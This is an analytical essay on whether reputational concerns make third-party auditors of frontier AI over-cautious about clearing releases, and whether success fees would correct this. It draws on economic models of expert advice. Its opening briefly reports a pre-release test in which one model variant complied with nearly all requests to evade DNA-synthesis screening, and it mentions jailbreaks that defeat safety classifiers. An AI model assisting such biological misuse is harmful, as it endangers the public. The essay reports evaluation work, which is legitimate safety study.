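# Do third-party auditors of frontier AI become over-cautious about release, and would success fees correct it?

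## What is being asked, and what counts as over-caution

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, now let outside organisations test many of those systems before release. These auditors look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards and report their findings to the developer, which usually decides for itself whether to release the system. Economists have long studied a similar role, that of an expert who advises on risky projects and whose future work depends on being thought competent. Several of their models predict that such an expert will recommend too few risky projects, and some economists propose paying her a bonus when a project she recommended succeeds. Whether either idea applies to AI auditors depends first on what "too few" would mean.

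SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, describes the events leading up to OpenAI's release of the model on 17 November 2026. SecureBio, which assesses how far AI models could help someone misuse biology, got access on 26 October. One of its tests measures whether an AI agent can get round the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to their orders. One early variant, tested with OpenAI's biological classifiers (separate filters that normally surround the model) switched off, refused only 2.1% of the requests. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

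Suppose OpenAI had instead asked on 30 October for a plain yes or no on the early version. Every variant with full production safeguards refused the task throughout the assessment, which favored a yes. But SecureBio points out that users might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), and that a developer might turn them off for trusted customers, which would leave only the refusals built into the model. An auditor in that position can clear a system it should have held (a wrongful clearance) or hold a system it should have cleared (a wrongful hold).

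Hindsight is a poor guide to which error, if any, an auditor has made. An auditor who is rightly 95% confident in each clearance will still see about one in twenty go wrong, without having made a mistake. But outsiders mostly have to judge by hindsight. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), which models how to pay such an adviser, likewise assumes that the organisation sees the recommendation and later learns whether the project worked, but never sees the adviser's evidence.

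A failed release is also much easier to see than a mistaken hold. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was delaying another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its own researchers had raised. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." No outside auditor made that decision, but it shows how a hold looks from the outside. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed the delay. One of them, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but he also said that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. So if the hold was a mistake, the public could not tell, and nobody can identify the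 people whose work GPT-6.1 Astra would have improved that October.

The asymmetry in visibility is a matter of degree. A developer knows what it loses from a delay and can complain. If it releases over the auditor's objection and nothing goes wrong, the objection starts to look mistaken. The same is true, to a lesser extent, if a rival releases a similar system without incident. Wrongful clearances can also stay hidden, since an attacker has little reason to reveal which model helped.

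### The efficient release threshold

Let p be the probability, on the evidence available, that a release goes well. Let G be the gain from a good release and L the loss from a bad one, both compared with holding and both counted across everyone affected. Clearing the system has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, and holding it has a value of zero. Clearing is the better choice when pG is at least (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

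p ≥ L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the efficient release threshold. If a bad release does as much harm as a good one does good, so that G = L, the threshold is 0.5 and the auditor should clear any system that is more likely than not to go well. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9. The auditor should then hold back a system with an 85% chance of going well, even though most such systems would have caused no trouble. An auditor is over-cautious only if its threshold is above L / (G + L), so a high threshold is not by itself evidence of over-caution.

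If L is still nine times G but the auditor insists on 0.95, it holds every system between 0.9 and 0.95, all of which it should have cleared. For a system just short of 0.95, the expected benefit lost is 0.95G − 0.05 × 9G, or about half of G. An auditor that errs as far in the other direction and clears a system at 0.85 incurs an expected loss of the same size, since 0.85G − 0.15 × 9G is minus half of G. Only the lax auditor's mistake becomes visible afterwards, because it occasionally leads to a public failure.

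Much of the practical disagreement is about G and L. A developer collects the revenue from a release and may bear only part of the harm to strangers. If its private loss from a failure is three times its private gain, its own threshold is 0.75, and it will think an auditor who applies a threshold of 0.9 on the public's behalf is too cautious. Its complaint would be sincere, but it would not be evidence that the auditor is over-cautious. Most holds are also temporary (OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after announcing the GPT-6.1 delay), so the gain at stake is often a few weeks of use. If G falls to a tenth of its value and L stays the same, a threshold of 0.5 rises to 0.91.

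There are no agreed values of G and L for a frontier model, and estimates of L for the worst outcomes, such as a pandemic that a model helped to start, can differ by orders of magnitude. Two people could therefore accept every test result and still disagree about whether an auditor is over-cautious. It is easier to compare the auditor's actual threshold with the one it would use if its reputation were not at stake. The difference between the two isolates the distortion that the economic models describe, though it does not settle the right value of L.

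### Reputation and career concerns

In those models reputation is a number, the probability that other people assign to the auditor being highly able, and they revise it by Bayes' rule as results come in. Take an auditor with a reputation of 0.5. Suppose outsiders believe that 99 in 100 of the systems an able auditor clears turn out well, against 91 in 100 for a less able one. After a good outcome the reputation becomes

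(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.91) ≈ 0.52

and after a failure it becomes

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.10.

One failure lowers the auditor's reputation about nineteen times as much as one success raises it. This alone doesn't prove that the auditor will be over-cautious, because failures are also nineteen times rarer than successes in this example, where outsiders expect 95 clearances in 100 to go well. Averaged over everything the auditor clears, its expected reputation stays at 0.5.

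Suppose the auditor privately gives a borderline system a 90% chance of going well, while outsiders, who see only the clearance, assume the usual 95%. If the auditor clears the system, its expected reputation is 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.48. If it holds the system, and outsiders infer nothing from the hold, its reputation stays at 0.50. The reputational wedge is this difference at the threshold, and it can lead the auditor to hold a system that deserved clearance.

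An auditor may also be averse to risking its reputation. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who can state the condition under which an action is a good idea. Stating the condition makes the advice more accurate, but it also lets the client learn whether the expert is competent. The expert leaves it out when his payoff is sufficiently concave in the client's belief about his competence, which roughly means that a fall in reputation hurts him more than an equal rise helps. Recommending a hold could protect an auditor in the same way, since its judgement of a system isn't tested if the system is never released.

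Reputation matters here only if it brings rewards. Economists use the term career concerns for the incentive people have because today's results affect their future reputation and income. For an AI auditor, the reward might be a contract, a grant or continued access to unreleased models, and the people who control those things may want different qualities. A funder worried about catastrophe may prize caution. A developer that picks its own auditor may prefer an easy one, which would push the threshold down. Critics also judge auditors on things other than ability. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. A hold might damage such an auditor's standing with those critics, whatever the evidence behind it.

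### Who audits frontier AI, and what auditors deliver

The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as work in which outside experts rigorously check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The proposal grades audits on four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. It places the best current practice at the lowest level and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Because so little existing work meets the full definition, it is more useful to call any outside organisation an auditor if it tests a system or checks the developer's safety claims.

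Such organisations include non-profits, companies and government bodies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a non-profit to which the company has begun giving employee-like access, along with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's conditions for independence include that an evaluator hold no equity in the developer it evaluates. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models, is part of a government ministry. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A government institute does not need a developer's fee to survive, but under a voluntary scheme it needs the developer's cooperation.

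Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release (Apollo Research, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, can see far more. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

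These organisations also deliver different things, which matters for the economics. Testing produces a measurement, such as the 2.1% refusal rate. Auditing checks a claim or a practice, such as whether the evidence supports the developer's statement that its safeguards work. Certifying goes further and declares that a system or company meets a set standard. Recommending release means advising on the decision itself, which requires a view of the benefits as well as the dangers. An auditor can test and audit without choosing a release threshold.

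Much of the published work seems to stop there. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models with their cyber safeguards disabled could break into a realistic company network, but offers no advice on release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's own safety document, includes sections on evaluations by the institute and by Apollo Research. A measurement can still serve as a warning, and an auditor worried about its reputation could slant the wording or choose harsher tests. But the adviser in the economic models recommends "go" or "don't go", and many AI auditors may never make such a recommendation.

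### Three separate questions

The problem can be split into questions that different kinds of evidence can address. One question is theoretical and asks whether, and under what assumptions, concern for reputation raises an adviser's threshold above the efficient one. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) derives a threshold that rises with the adviser's reputation, given a condition on how much more a failure hurts an adviser of high standing. Other assumptions could weaken or reverse the effect.

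Another question is whether AI auditors meet those assumptions. They would have to influence releases, outsiders would have to connect a later failure with their advice, and their future income would have to depend on the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if findings have little influence on developers' decisions. In that case an auditor's threshold, however high, would delay few releases. No published study appears to have measured such a threshold directly, so the evidence has to come from experiments, auditors in other industries and what AI auditors have done so far.

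The last question is whether, even if AI auditors are over-cautious, a success fee would correct the error without doing too much harm, and do so better than the alternatives. A success fee is a payment the auditor receives only if a system it cleared is released and no specified failure follows. It would make clearing more attractive, and a fee of the right size could in principle cancel the reputational wedge. Too large a fee would push the auditor's threshold below the efficient level. In the example where L is nine times G, moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 replaces too much caution with too little, and the expected loss is the same. The fee would also give the auditor a financial stake in release, which is in tension with the independence that makes an outside opinion worth having.

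## Models of why reputation raises the bar for clearance

Holmstrom (1999), in an essay first written in 1982, pointed out that other employers revise their view of a manager's talent when they see how his investments turn out, so even a manager on a fixed salary has something to lose from a failure. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa (1986), in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, developed this idea into a model in which managers and their superiors disagree about risk even though nobody shirks. In the 1984 working-paper version, the manager can keep quiet about an investment but can't misdescribe it, and the firm accepts fewer investments than its cost of capital would justify. The manager's own dislike of risk matters a great deal, though. In Holmstrom's simplest example, superiors can check the manager's evidence, and the good and bad news about his talent balance out on average.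 A risk-neutral manager will then propose whatever the firm would like best, and only a risk-averse one will hide projects.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert whose evidence nobody can check. Outsiders judge her competence by later comparing her report with the truth. She will almost never report exactly what she saw. In the paper's main examples, she shades her report toward what everyone already expected, because outsiders tend to attribute an extreme report to bad information. Suppose an expert's reading of a system is right 70% of the time. In the simplest version of the model, she can be honest only if outsiders initially give the system between a 30% and a 70% chance of being safe. If they start at 90%, an expert who sees a warning sign still gives the system a 79% chance of being safe, and she is more likely to look competent if she calls it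 safe. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) found that such an expert can credibly send at most two messages, which convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength. Her advice can therefore shrink to a yes or a no even when she is free to write a graded report.

The expert in that example errs toward clearance because outsiders always learn the truth eventually, whatever she says. When a release is held, outsiders usually don't learn the truth, so the error shifts toward caution.

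### How the reputational wedge arises

In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich assume that outsiders learn how a project would have gone only if the adviser clears it. A project is equally likely to be good or bad. The adviser privately sees a signal x between 0 and 1, with higher values pointing to a good project. Able advisers get more informative signals than less able ones, and the parameters h and l measure how informative the two kinds of signal are. Her reputation is ρ, and nobody knows whether she is able, including the adviser herself. Her confidence that the project will succeed is

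p(x) = (1 − b)/2 + bx, where b = ρh + (1 − ρ)l

In the numerical benchmark, h is 0.8, l is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, so b is 0.5. Her confidence then ranges from 0.25 at the worst signal to 0.75 at the best, with every value in between equally likely. A success gains the organisation as much as a failure loses it, so the efficient threshold is 0.5. She should clear every project with a signal above 0.5, which is half of all projects.

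Suppose she follows that rule. A hold tells outsiders nothing about her, because able and less able advisers get high signals equally often in this model and nobody sees how the held project would have turned out. Her reputation stays at 0.50. A clearance does tell them something. Of the projects an able adviser clears, 70% succeed, against 55% for a less able one. By Bayes' rule her reputation after a success is

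(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 0.56

and after a failure it is

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.40.

Of the projects she clears, 62.5% succeed, so her average reputation after clearing one is 0.625 × 0.56 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.50. Clearing projects therefore does not lower her reputation on average. But when her confidence in a project is right at the threshold of 0.5, she expects a reputation of 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.48. This is lower because outsiders judge her by the average cleared project, and she knows that this one is worse than average.

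This is a selection argument, and it doesn't require the adviser to dislike risk. For any signal cutoff z, the wedge is

K(z) = γρ(1 − ρ)(h − l)bz(1 − z) / (1 − b²z²)

where γ is how much the adviser values reputation. At z = 0.5 in the benchmark, with γ set to 1, the formula gives the 0.02 that separates 0.50 from 0.48. The wedge disappears if able advisers are no better informed than the rest (h = l) or if outsiders are already certain about her (ρ is 0 or 1). It also disappears if she clears everything or nothing, because outsiders then can't learn anything from her choices.

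The adviser's response to the wedge depends on how much she cares about the project's outcome. In the benchmark, she gains 0.4 if a cleared project succeeds and loses 0.4 if it fails, on a scale where moving her reputation from certainly incompetent to certainly able is worth 1. At a confidence of 0.5, the expected gain and loss cancel, so only the wedge affects her choice and she holds. As her confidence rises, her stake in the project increasingly favors clearing. It offsets the wedge at a signal of about 0.55, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.525, so she clears 45% of projects instead of 50%.

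That distortion is modest. The projects she wrongly holds are all close to break-even, and without them the organisation loses only about 1% of the value it would get from perfect advice. Lukyanov and his co-authors present the benchmark as a check that their assumptions are consistent, not as an estimate, so the 5 percentage points shouldn't be applied to AI auditors. The formulas are more useful for showing what increases the distortion.

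### An auditor with no stake in the outcome

The adviser's stake in the project turns out to be doing a lot of work. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* always gives her one, so what follows is an inference from its equations and not a result that its authors state. If the benchmark stays the same except that the stake shrinks, her threshold moves as follows:

| Stake in the project, relative to the benchmark | Lowest confidence at which she clears | Share of projects she clears |
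|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.525 | 45% |
| Half | 0.55 | 40% |
| A quarter | 0.59 | 32% |
| A tenth | 0.66 | 17% |
| A hundredth | 0.74 | 2% |

Her confidence never exceeds 0.75, so in the last row she holds almost everything. With no stake, no threshold between the extremes can be an equilibrium. The wedge is positive at every such threshold, so an adviser whose confidence is exactly at the threshold always prefers to hold. If she raises the threshold, outsiders expect better projects from her, the new marginal project again falls short of the average, and she has a reason to raise the threshold further.

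Holmstrom had found the same unravelling in 1982. His manager privately learns the chance that a project would succeed if he is talented, while an untalented manager succeeds half the time. Suppose he has an even chance of being talented and invests whenever it is worthwhile for the firm. His reputation goes to 0.60 after a success and 0.33 after a failure. With a project that is just worthwhile, his expected reputation is 0.47, below the 0.50 he started with, so he would rather not invest. In the only equilibrium, he never invests. Holmstrom compares this with the used-car market, where good cars can disappear because buyers can't tell them from bad ones.

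In the model with no stake, holding everything is the more natural reading of the limit because the thresholds in the table move toward it, but an auditor could formally also clear everything or toss a coin. If outsiders knew that its advice carried no information, they would have no reason to revise their opinion of it, so it would lose nothing.

An AI auditor's stake in this sense can be financial, and an evaluator with no equity in the developer, which is one of Anthropic's conditions for independence, lacks the most obvious kind. But an auditor can also have a stake because it cares what happens. People often go into AI evaluation because they worry about the harm a bad release could cause, and the model counts that concern as a loss from failure. It would restore a sensible threshold only if it came with a matching concern for the good a release does. An auditor that cares about disasters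 but not benefits has an additional reason to hold a release, and in the model it too holds every release.

No real auditor could do that for long, because developers would stop hiring it. The model leaves out this pressure to keep clients. In the benchmark the wedge never gets much above 0.02, so an auditor with no stake in whether releases go well would clear everything if keeping the client happy were worth even slightly more than that. The inference is therefore best read as a warning that an auditor with no such stake has a threshold that depends heavily on small outside pressures, some of which push toward clearance.

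### Whether a better reputation brings more caution

One might expect a famous auditor to be more cautious than an obscure one, since it has further to fall. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, by Lukyanov and Vlasova, sets out to show when this is true. Let S be what the expert's career gains from a success, F what it loses from a failure, and B any bonus for success. She clears a project if her confidence is at least

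F / (S + F + B)

Without a bonus, this formula has the same form as the efficient release threshold, L / (G + L), but with the expert's own reputational gains and losses in place of everyone else's. It therefore doesn't depend on how much harm a bad release would do. If a failure hurts her reputation three times as much as a success helps it, she requires a confidence of 0.75, whether a failed release means an embarrassing chatbot or a pandemic. Her threshold could therefore also be far too low when L is very large compared with G.

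The formula takes S and F as given, but under Bayes' rule they depend on the threshold. With the reputations from the earlier benchmark, F is 0.10 and S is 0.06, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.625. That equals the average confidence of the projects the adviser was clearing, which must be higher than the threshold she was using. If she raises her threshold to 0.625, the average rises too, and the same unravelling begins. An expert with no bonus, whose career rewards rise in proportion to her reputation, therefore has no stable threshold short of holding every project. The formula is safest to use for describing how she responds when the reputational stakes are fixed.

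For the threshold to rise with reputation, Lukyanov and Vlasova need a condition they call relative diagnosticity. Write S′ and F′ for the amounts by which S and F change as the expert's reputation rises, and p for her threshold. The condition is

pS′ − (1 − p)F′ ≤ 0

Reputation raises the bar for clearance only if clearing a project at the threshold becomes a worse bet for an expert's career as her standing improves. This can happen if a failure hurts an eminent expert more than an unknown one, while a success helps her no more.

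Under ordinary updating, though, an adviser with a high reputation loses less from a failure than one with a middling reputation. With the earlier success rates of 70% for able advisers and 55% for the rest, a failure lowers a reputation of 0.5 by 0.1, one of 0.8 by 0.07 and one of 0.95 by about 0.02, because outsiders who are nearly sure that an adviser is able put a failure down to bad luck. The condition can still hold, because the gain from a success shrinks even faster. But if the adviser also cares about other things, a smaller reputational loss counts for less against them. In the model of *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, with the stake held at its benchmark level, the threshold is 0.525 for an adviser with a reputation of 0.5, 0.523 at 0.8 and 0.508 at 0.95, so the most eminent of the three is the least distorted.

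Lukyanov and Vlasova support their condition with an example in which signals are normally distributed, but the derivation contains a sign error. In it, a higher reputation before a failure leads to a lower reputation after the failure, whereas Bayes' rule implies the opposite. The February 2026 version assumes the condition for experts whose reputation is high enough and sketches an argument that it holds with normally distributed signals.

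The condition could well hold in some markets for a different reason. If a few developers hire nearly all the auditors, and hire only those above some level of standing, career rewards would drop sharply below that level. An auditor just above it would have much to lose from a small fall in standing and little to gain from a small rise. Whether this happens depends on how developers and funders choose auditors, and can't be determined from updating alone.

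Lukyanov and Vlasova also describe cases in which their result fails. If the gain from success grows quickly enough with reputation, well-known experts take more risk than unknown ones, as happens in a simple example they construct. An unknown expert may also clear risky projects early on because a success would build her reputation and benefit her for the rest of her career. In their two-period example, an expert with a reputation of 0.2 clears more readily than she would if only the present counted, one at 0.5 behaves about the same, and one at 0.8 is more cautious. A new evaluation organisation that wanted to build a track record might therefore be bolder than an established one, at least if outsiders would give it credit for clearances that went well.

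### When the developer doesn't follow the advice

In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, the adviser's threshold for clearing the risky option doesn't depend on how likely the client is to act on her recommendation. The model therefore implies that an auditor with little influence would be no more willing to clear a release than one whose advice is always followed. If the client doesn't act, nobody learns anything and the adviser's reputation stays where it was, just as if she had recommended the safe option. The probability that the client acts therefore multiplies the whole expected gain or loss from clearing and can't change its sign. In the benchmark, the marginal adviser keeps a reputation of 0.50 by holding. If she clears, she expects 0.48 when the client always acts and 0.49 when the client acts half the time, so she holds in both cases.

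The 2026 version concludes instead that stricter gatekeeping by the client makes experts more cautious. The results differ because Lukyanov and Vlasova now count the expert's career value only when the client carries out the risky recommendation. If the client doesn't act on her clearance, the expert gets nothing, rather than keeping her existing reputation. It would be odd for an auditor to lose everything because a client declined to act, so the 2025 version seems more realistic. However, the 2025 version assumes that outsiders infer nothing from the client's refusal. If they took it as a sign that the client had found a flaw the auditor missed, the threshold could change.

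Both versions also assume that the client always follows a recommendation to hold a project. AI developers don't have to, and when one overrides a public objection, outsiders can compare the objection with the outcome. Suppose that, in the benchmark, the adviser uses the efficient threshold and the client releases every held project anyway. Of the projects an able adviser holds, 30% would succeed, compared with 45% for a less able one. The adviser's reputation therefore falls to 0.40 if a project she opposed succeeds and rises to 0.56 if it fails. For a project at the threshold, her expected reputation is 0.48 whether she holds or clears it, so the wedge disappears. If the client overrides half of her holds, her expected reputation after holding such a project is 0.49, and the wedge is half its original size.

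So for an AI auditor, the chance that the developer ignores a clearance matters much less than the chance that it ignores a hold. This is also an inference from the model, and it applies only if outsiders know about the hold. If the auditor's objection stays confidential, an override doesn't affect its public reputation, although the developer will still remember who was right. As overrides become more common and more visible, the auditor's position also becomes more like that of the expert in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, whose report outsiders can always check. That expert is under pressure to agree with the prevailing expectation, which favors clearance if most people expect a release to go well.

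When a release goes smoothly, outsiders see only that the system was used and nothing terrible happened. The models also assume that this outcome depends only on the project's quality, but a developer may take more or less care depending on who cleared the system.

### Auditors who know how good they are

In the models so far, the adviser knows no more about her own ability than outsiders do. Chen (2015), in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, dropped that assumption and found the opposite distortion. In her model, a manager chooses between a safe project with a known return and a risky one that is more likely to succeed if she is talented. A manager who knows she is talented therefore has more reason to choose the risky project. Outsiders know this, so they treat choosing the safe project as a sign of low ability. Under a fairly mild condition on success rates, a manager who takes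 the risky project and fails ends up with a better reputation than one who chose the safe project. Every manager then takes too much risk, however much she dislikes swings in her reputation. Holmstrom had already noted that an undervalued manager might take risks to prove himself.

Chen's result is the most serious challenge to the prediction of over-caution, but it doesn't carry over directly to auditors. A talented manager makes her project succeed, while a talented auditor mostly knows more about whether a system is dangerous. Expert testing makes the system safer only if the developer fixes what the experts find. Rasmusen draws this distinction in a study of why people avoid choices whose odds are unclear. In that study, ability means skill at estimating the chance of success, and an agent who already dislikes risk avoids choices that would reveal his estimates, because a bad estimate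 can make him look stupid.

When ability means accuracy, it is harder to determine which way an expert's knowledge of her own ability shifts her report. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, the direction depends on what outsiders expect her to report. If they expect her raw evidence, she still shades her report toward the expected answer, but the abler she is, the less she does this. If they expect her overall judgement, she exaggerates it, because good experts tend to hold more extreme views and she wants to sound like one.

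The benchmark from *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* also produces Chen's result for a yes-or-no recommendation, if it is changed so that each adviser knows her own ability. An able adviser's confidence that a project will succeed then ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and a less able adviser's from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose a failure does somewhat more harm than a success does good, so that the efficient threshold for clearing is 0.55. Able advisers clear 44% of projects and less able ones only 25%, because weak evidence seldom raises confidence to 0.55. Clearing is therefore a sign of ability, and an adviser who clears a project that fails still has a higher reputation (0.53) than one who holds (0.43).

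With a threshold of 0.45, the result reverses. Less able advisers clear 75% of projects and able ones clear 56%, so a hold is now a sign of ability. An adviser who holds gets a reputation of 0.64, compared with 0.49 for one whose clearance succeeds. Advisers who know their own ability lean toward whichever recommendation takes stronger evidence to reach.

For frontier AI, the decision that signals a good auditor may well be a hold. Developers mostly submit systems that they have tested themselves and intend to release. If outsiders think such a system has a 95% chance of going well and the efficient threshold for clearance is 90%, an auditor with poor evidence will nearly always clear it, and only one with good evidence will find a reason to object. Auditors who know they are good would then want to be seen finding problems, so Chen's argument would add to over-caution instead of reversing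 it. If the possible losses are large enough to raise the threshold to 99%, clearing a system takes unusually good evidence, so clearance would signal ability instead. Because there is no agreement on the size of those losses, nobody can say with confidence whether auditors' private knowledge of their ability would make them more or less cautious.

Chen suggests that an agent is unlikely to know more about her own ability than an employer who monitors her closely and evaluates her often, but likely to know more if she works at arm's length or has long experience. Whether an AI evaluation organisation has private information about its ability therefore depends on the audience. A developer that hosts an embedded evaluator can watch it work for weeks and may know its strengths about as well as it does. Funders and the public see only a finished report, while the organisation knows how many hours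 went into it, which tests it ran out of time for and how good its best people are.

An auditor knows much less about how accurate its judgements of rare disasters are. People learn how accurate they are only if they find out when they were wrong. An auditor that warns of a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe will rarely find out whether it was right, and if the developer respects a hold, nobody sees what the release would have done. For such judgements, the original assumption that nobody knows the adviser's ability seems about right. It fits less well for work that brings frequent feedback, such as predicting whether attackers will get around a particular safeguard in the first weeks after release.

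Some audit findings require little judgement. Chen also shows that if outsiders can verify a project's quality, an adviser who doesn't know her own ability will reveal that quality, and the outcome is efficient. A model's refusal rate on a fixed set of requests is close to verifiable in this sense, at least when someone else can rerun the test on the same version of the model. The auditor then has little room to be over-cautious about the number itself, though more in choosing the tests and wording the findings.

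Reputation concerns can also lead to too much investigation before a decision. *Managerial career concerns and investments in information*, by Milbourn, Shockley and Thakor, models managers who choose projects efficiently but also decide, unobserved, how carefully to study each project before investing. If outsiders see results only for the projects that go ahead, a manager has reason to study each one more than is worthwhile, because a failure she screens out in advance can't damage her reputation. An AI auditor in that position might have a reasonable release threshold and still ask for another three weeks of testing.

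## Models in which the deployer's effort depends on the auditor's reputation

In the models described so far, the success of a cleared project depends only on the project itself. Usually the client's effort matters too, and it may depend on who advised him. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, model an expert who advises one client after another. When she recommends a project, the client decides how much effort to put into it, and the project succeeds only if it is good and he carries it out well. Effort is more worthwhile on a project that is likely to be good, so clients work harder for an expert they trust. The main application is surgery, where the result depends partly on how closely the patient and the care team follow the treatment plan. Lukyanov and Vlasova cite research that found that patients who trusted their doctors followed their treatment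 more closely.

Trust can then make a failure more damaging. Suppose an expert has a reputation of 0.5, and that 90% of the projects an able expert recommends are good, against 60% for a less able one. Let effort, e, be the probability that a good project succeeds. After a success, her reputation is

(0.5 × 0.9e) / (0.5 × 0.9e + 0.5 × 0.6e) = 0.60

whatever the effort, because e cancels out. After a failure it is

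(1 − 0.9e) / [(1 − 0.9e) + (1 − 0.6e)]

which comes to 0.47 when effort is 0.3 and 0.29 when effort is 0.9. If the client was careless, the failure could easily be his fault. If he worked hard, outsiders have little left to blame except the advice.

In the simplest version of the model, effort e reduces the client's payoff by e²/2, and the client chooses a level of effort equal to his confidence that the project is good. His effort is 0.63 when the expert has a reputation of 0.1 and 0.87 when she has a reputation of 0.9. The experts' recommendations succeed 40% and 76% of the time, respectively. The trusted expert chooses better projects, but her clients also work harder, so the gap in success rates is much wider than the gap in project quality. Anyone who judged the two experts by their records would therefore overestimate the difference in their judgement.

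Lukyanov and Vlasova concluded that an expert's bar for recommending a project rises with her reputation. Their argument requires a failure to be at least as informative about ability as a success, which in the example above is true only if effort is at least two thirds. They also assumed that the value of reputation is convex, so that each further gain is worth more than the last, and argued that the risk of failure then dominates at high reputations. But convexity works the other way, because harder work by the client spreads out the expert's possible future reputations without changing their average, and an expert with a convex value of reputation prefers more spread. At an effort of 0.9, for example, her recommendations succeed 67.5% of the time, and her average future reputation is 0.675 × 0.60 + 0.325 × 0.29, which is still 0.50.

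The prediction that a failure lowers an expert's reputation more when that reputation is higher is also only partly right. In the simplest version of the model, a failure lowers a reputation of 0.5 by 0.13, one of 0.7 by 0.15 and one of 0.9 by 0.10. When reputation is already very high, the client's extra effort affects the size of the drop less than outsiders' existing confidence in the expert does.

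### What changed in the 2026 revision

Lukyanov and Vlasova revised the paper in 2026 and retitled it *Endogenous Vindication*. In the 2025 version the expert knew her own ability, but in the revision nobody knows it, including her. She can release a favorable certificate to a series of clients, who can't go ahead without it. She cares about how well the clients do and about her future income, which depends on her reputation.

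The revised paper examines whether lowering the client's cost of following advice leads the expert to give more of it. A lower fixed cost, which the client incurs once if he goes ahead at all, never reduces the amount of advice. It doesn't change how hard he works, so the outcome reveals no more about the expert than before. A lower marginal cost, the cost of each additional unit of effort, can reduce the amount of advice. The client works harder, so a failure reveals more about the expert, who may stop giving advice for good. The client then loses the whole benefit of the advice, and the public learns nothing more about the expert.

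A one-period example, simpler than the published model, shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert again has a reputation of 0.5 and values a reputation of π at π − π²/2, so each gain is worth less than the last. She also puts a weight of 2% on the surplus of her client, who values a success at 1. If the cost of effort falls to a third of its original level, he might raise his effort from 0.3 to 0.9, and his expected surplus would triple from about 0.11 to 0.34. But the variance of the expert's reputation after the outcome would rise about sevenfold, from 0.003 to 0.021. At the original cost, she gains 0.0023 from the client's surplus and loses 0.0015 from the uncertainty, so she gives advice. At the lower cost, she gains 0.0068 but loses 0.0104, so she says nothing.

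In this example, the reversal happens only if the expert puts a weight of between about 1.3% and 3.1% on the client's surplus. With a lower weight she is silent in both cases, and with a higher weight she gives advice in both. Lukyanov and Vlasova likewise prove that the reversal is possible, not that it is typical. Their proof holds however patient the expert is and for a range of parameter values, but it assumes constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that she dislikes a gamble of a given size equally at every income.

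In the revised model, the expert withholds advice only if she is somewhat risk-averse about her reputation. If she values reputation linearly, she never withholds advice, because her expected reputation is the same whether she speaks or not. A convex value gives her no reason to withhold either, which is hard to reconcile with the argument of the 2025 version.

This seems to conflict with *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, where an adviser with a linear value of reputation still holds back worthwhile projects. The models differ in what the expert knows that outsiders don't. In the static model, her confidence varies continuously from project to project, so she can know that a borderline project is worse than the average one that outsiders assume. In the revised dynamic model, an expert who releases a certificate has no such private doubts. She expects her reputation to stay the same on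 average, so releasing the certificate hurts her only if she dislikes the uncertainty.

Neither paper derives what happens when the static adviser's client also has to put in effort, but it follows from the static model's equations if a good project succeeds with probability e, the client's effort. For a project at the efficient threshold, the reputational wedge is then 0.003 when e is 0.3, 0.015 when e is 0.9 and the original 0.02 when a good project always succeeds. A harder-working client can therefore make even a risk-neutral adviser more reluctant, provided that the adviser has private doubts about borderline projects. An auditor that publishes all its test results has less scope for private doubts than one that announces only a yes or a no.

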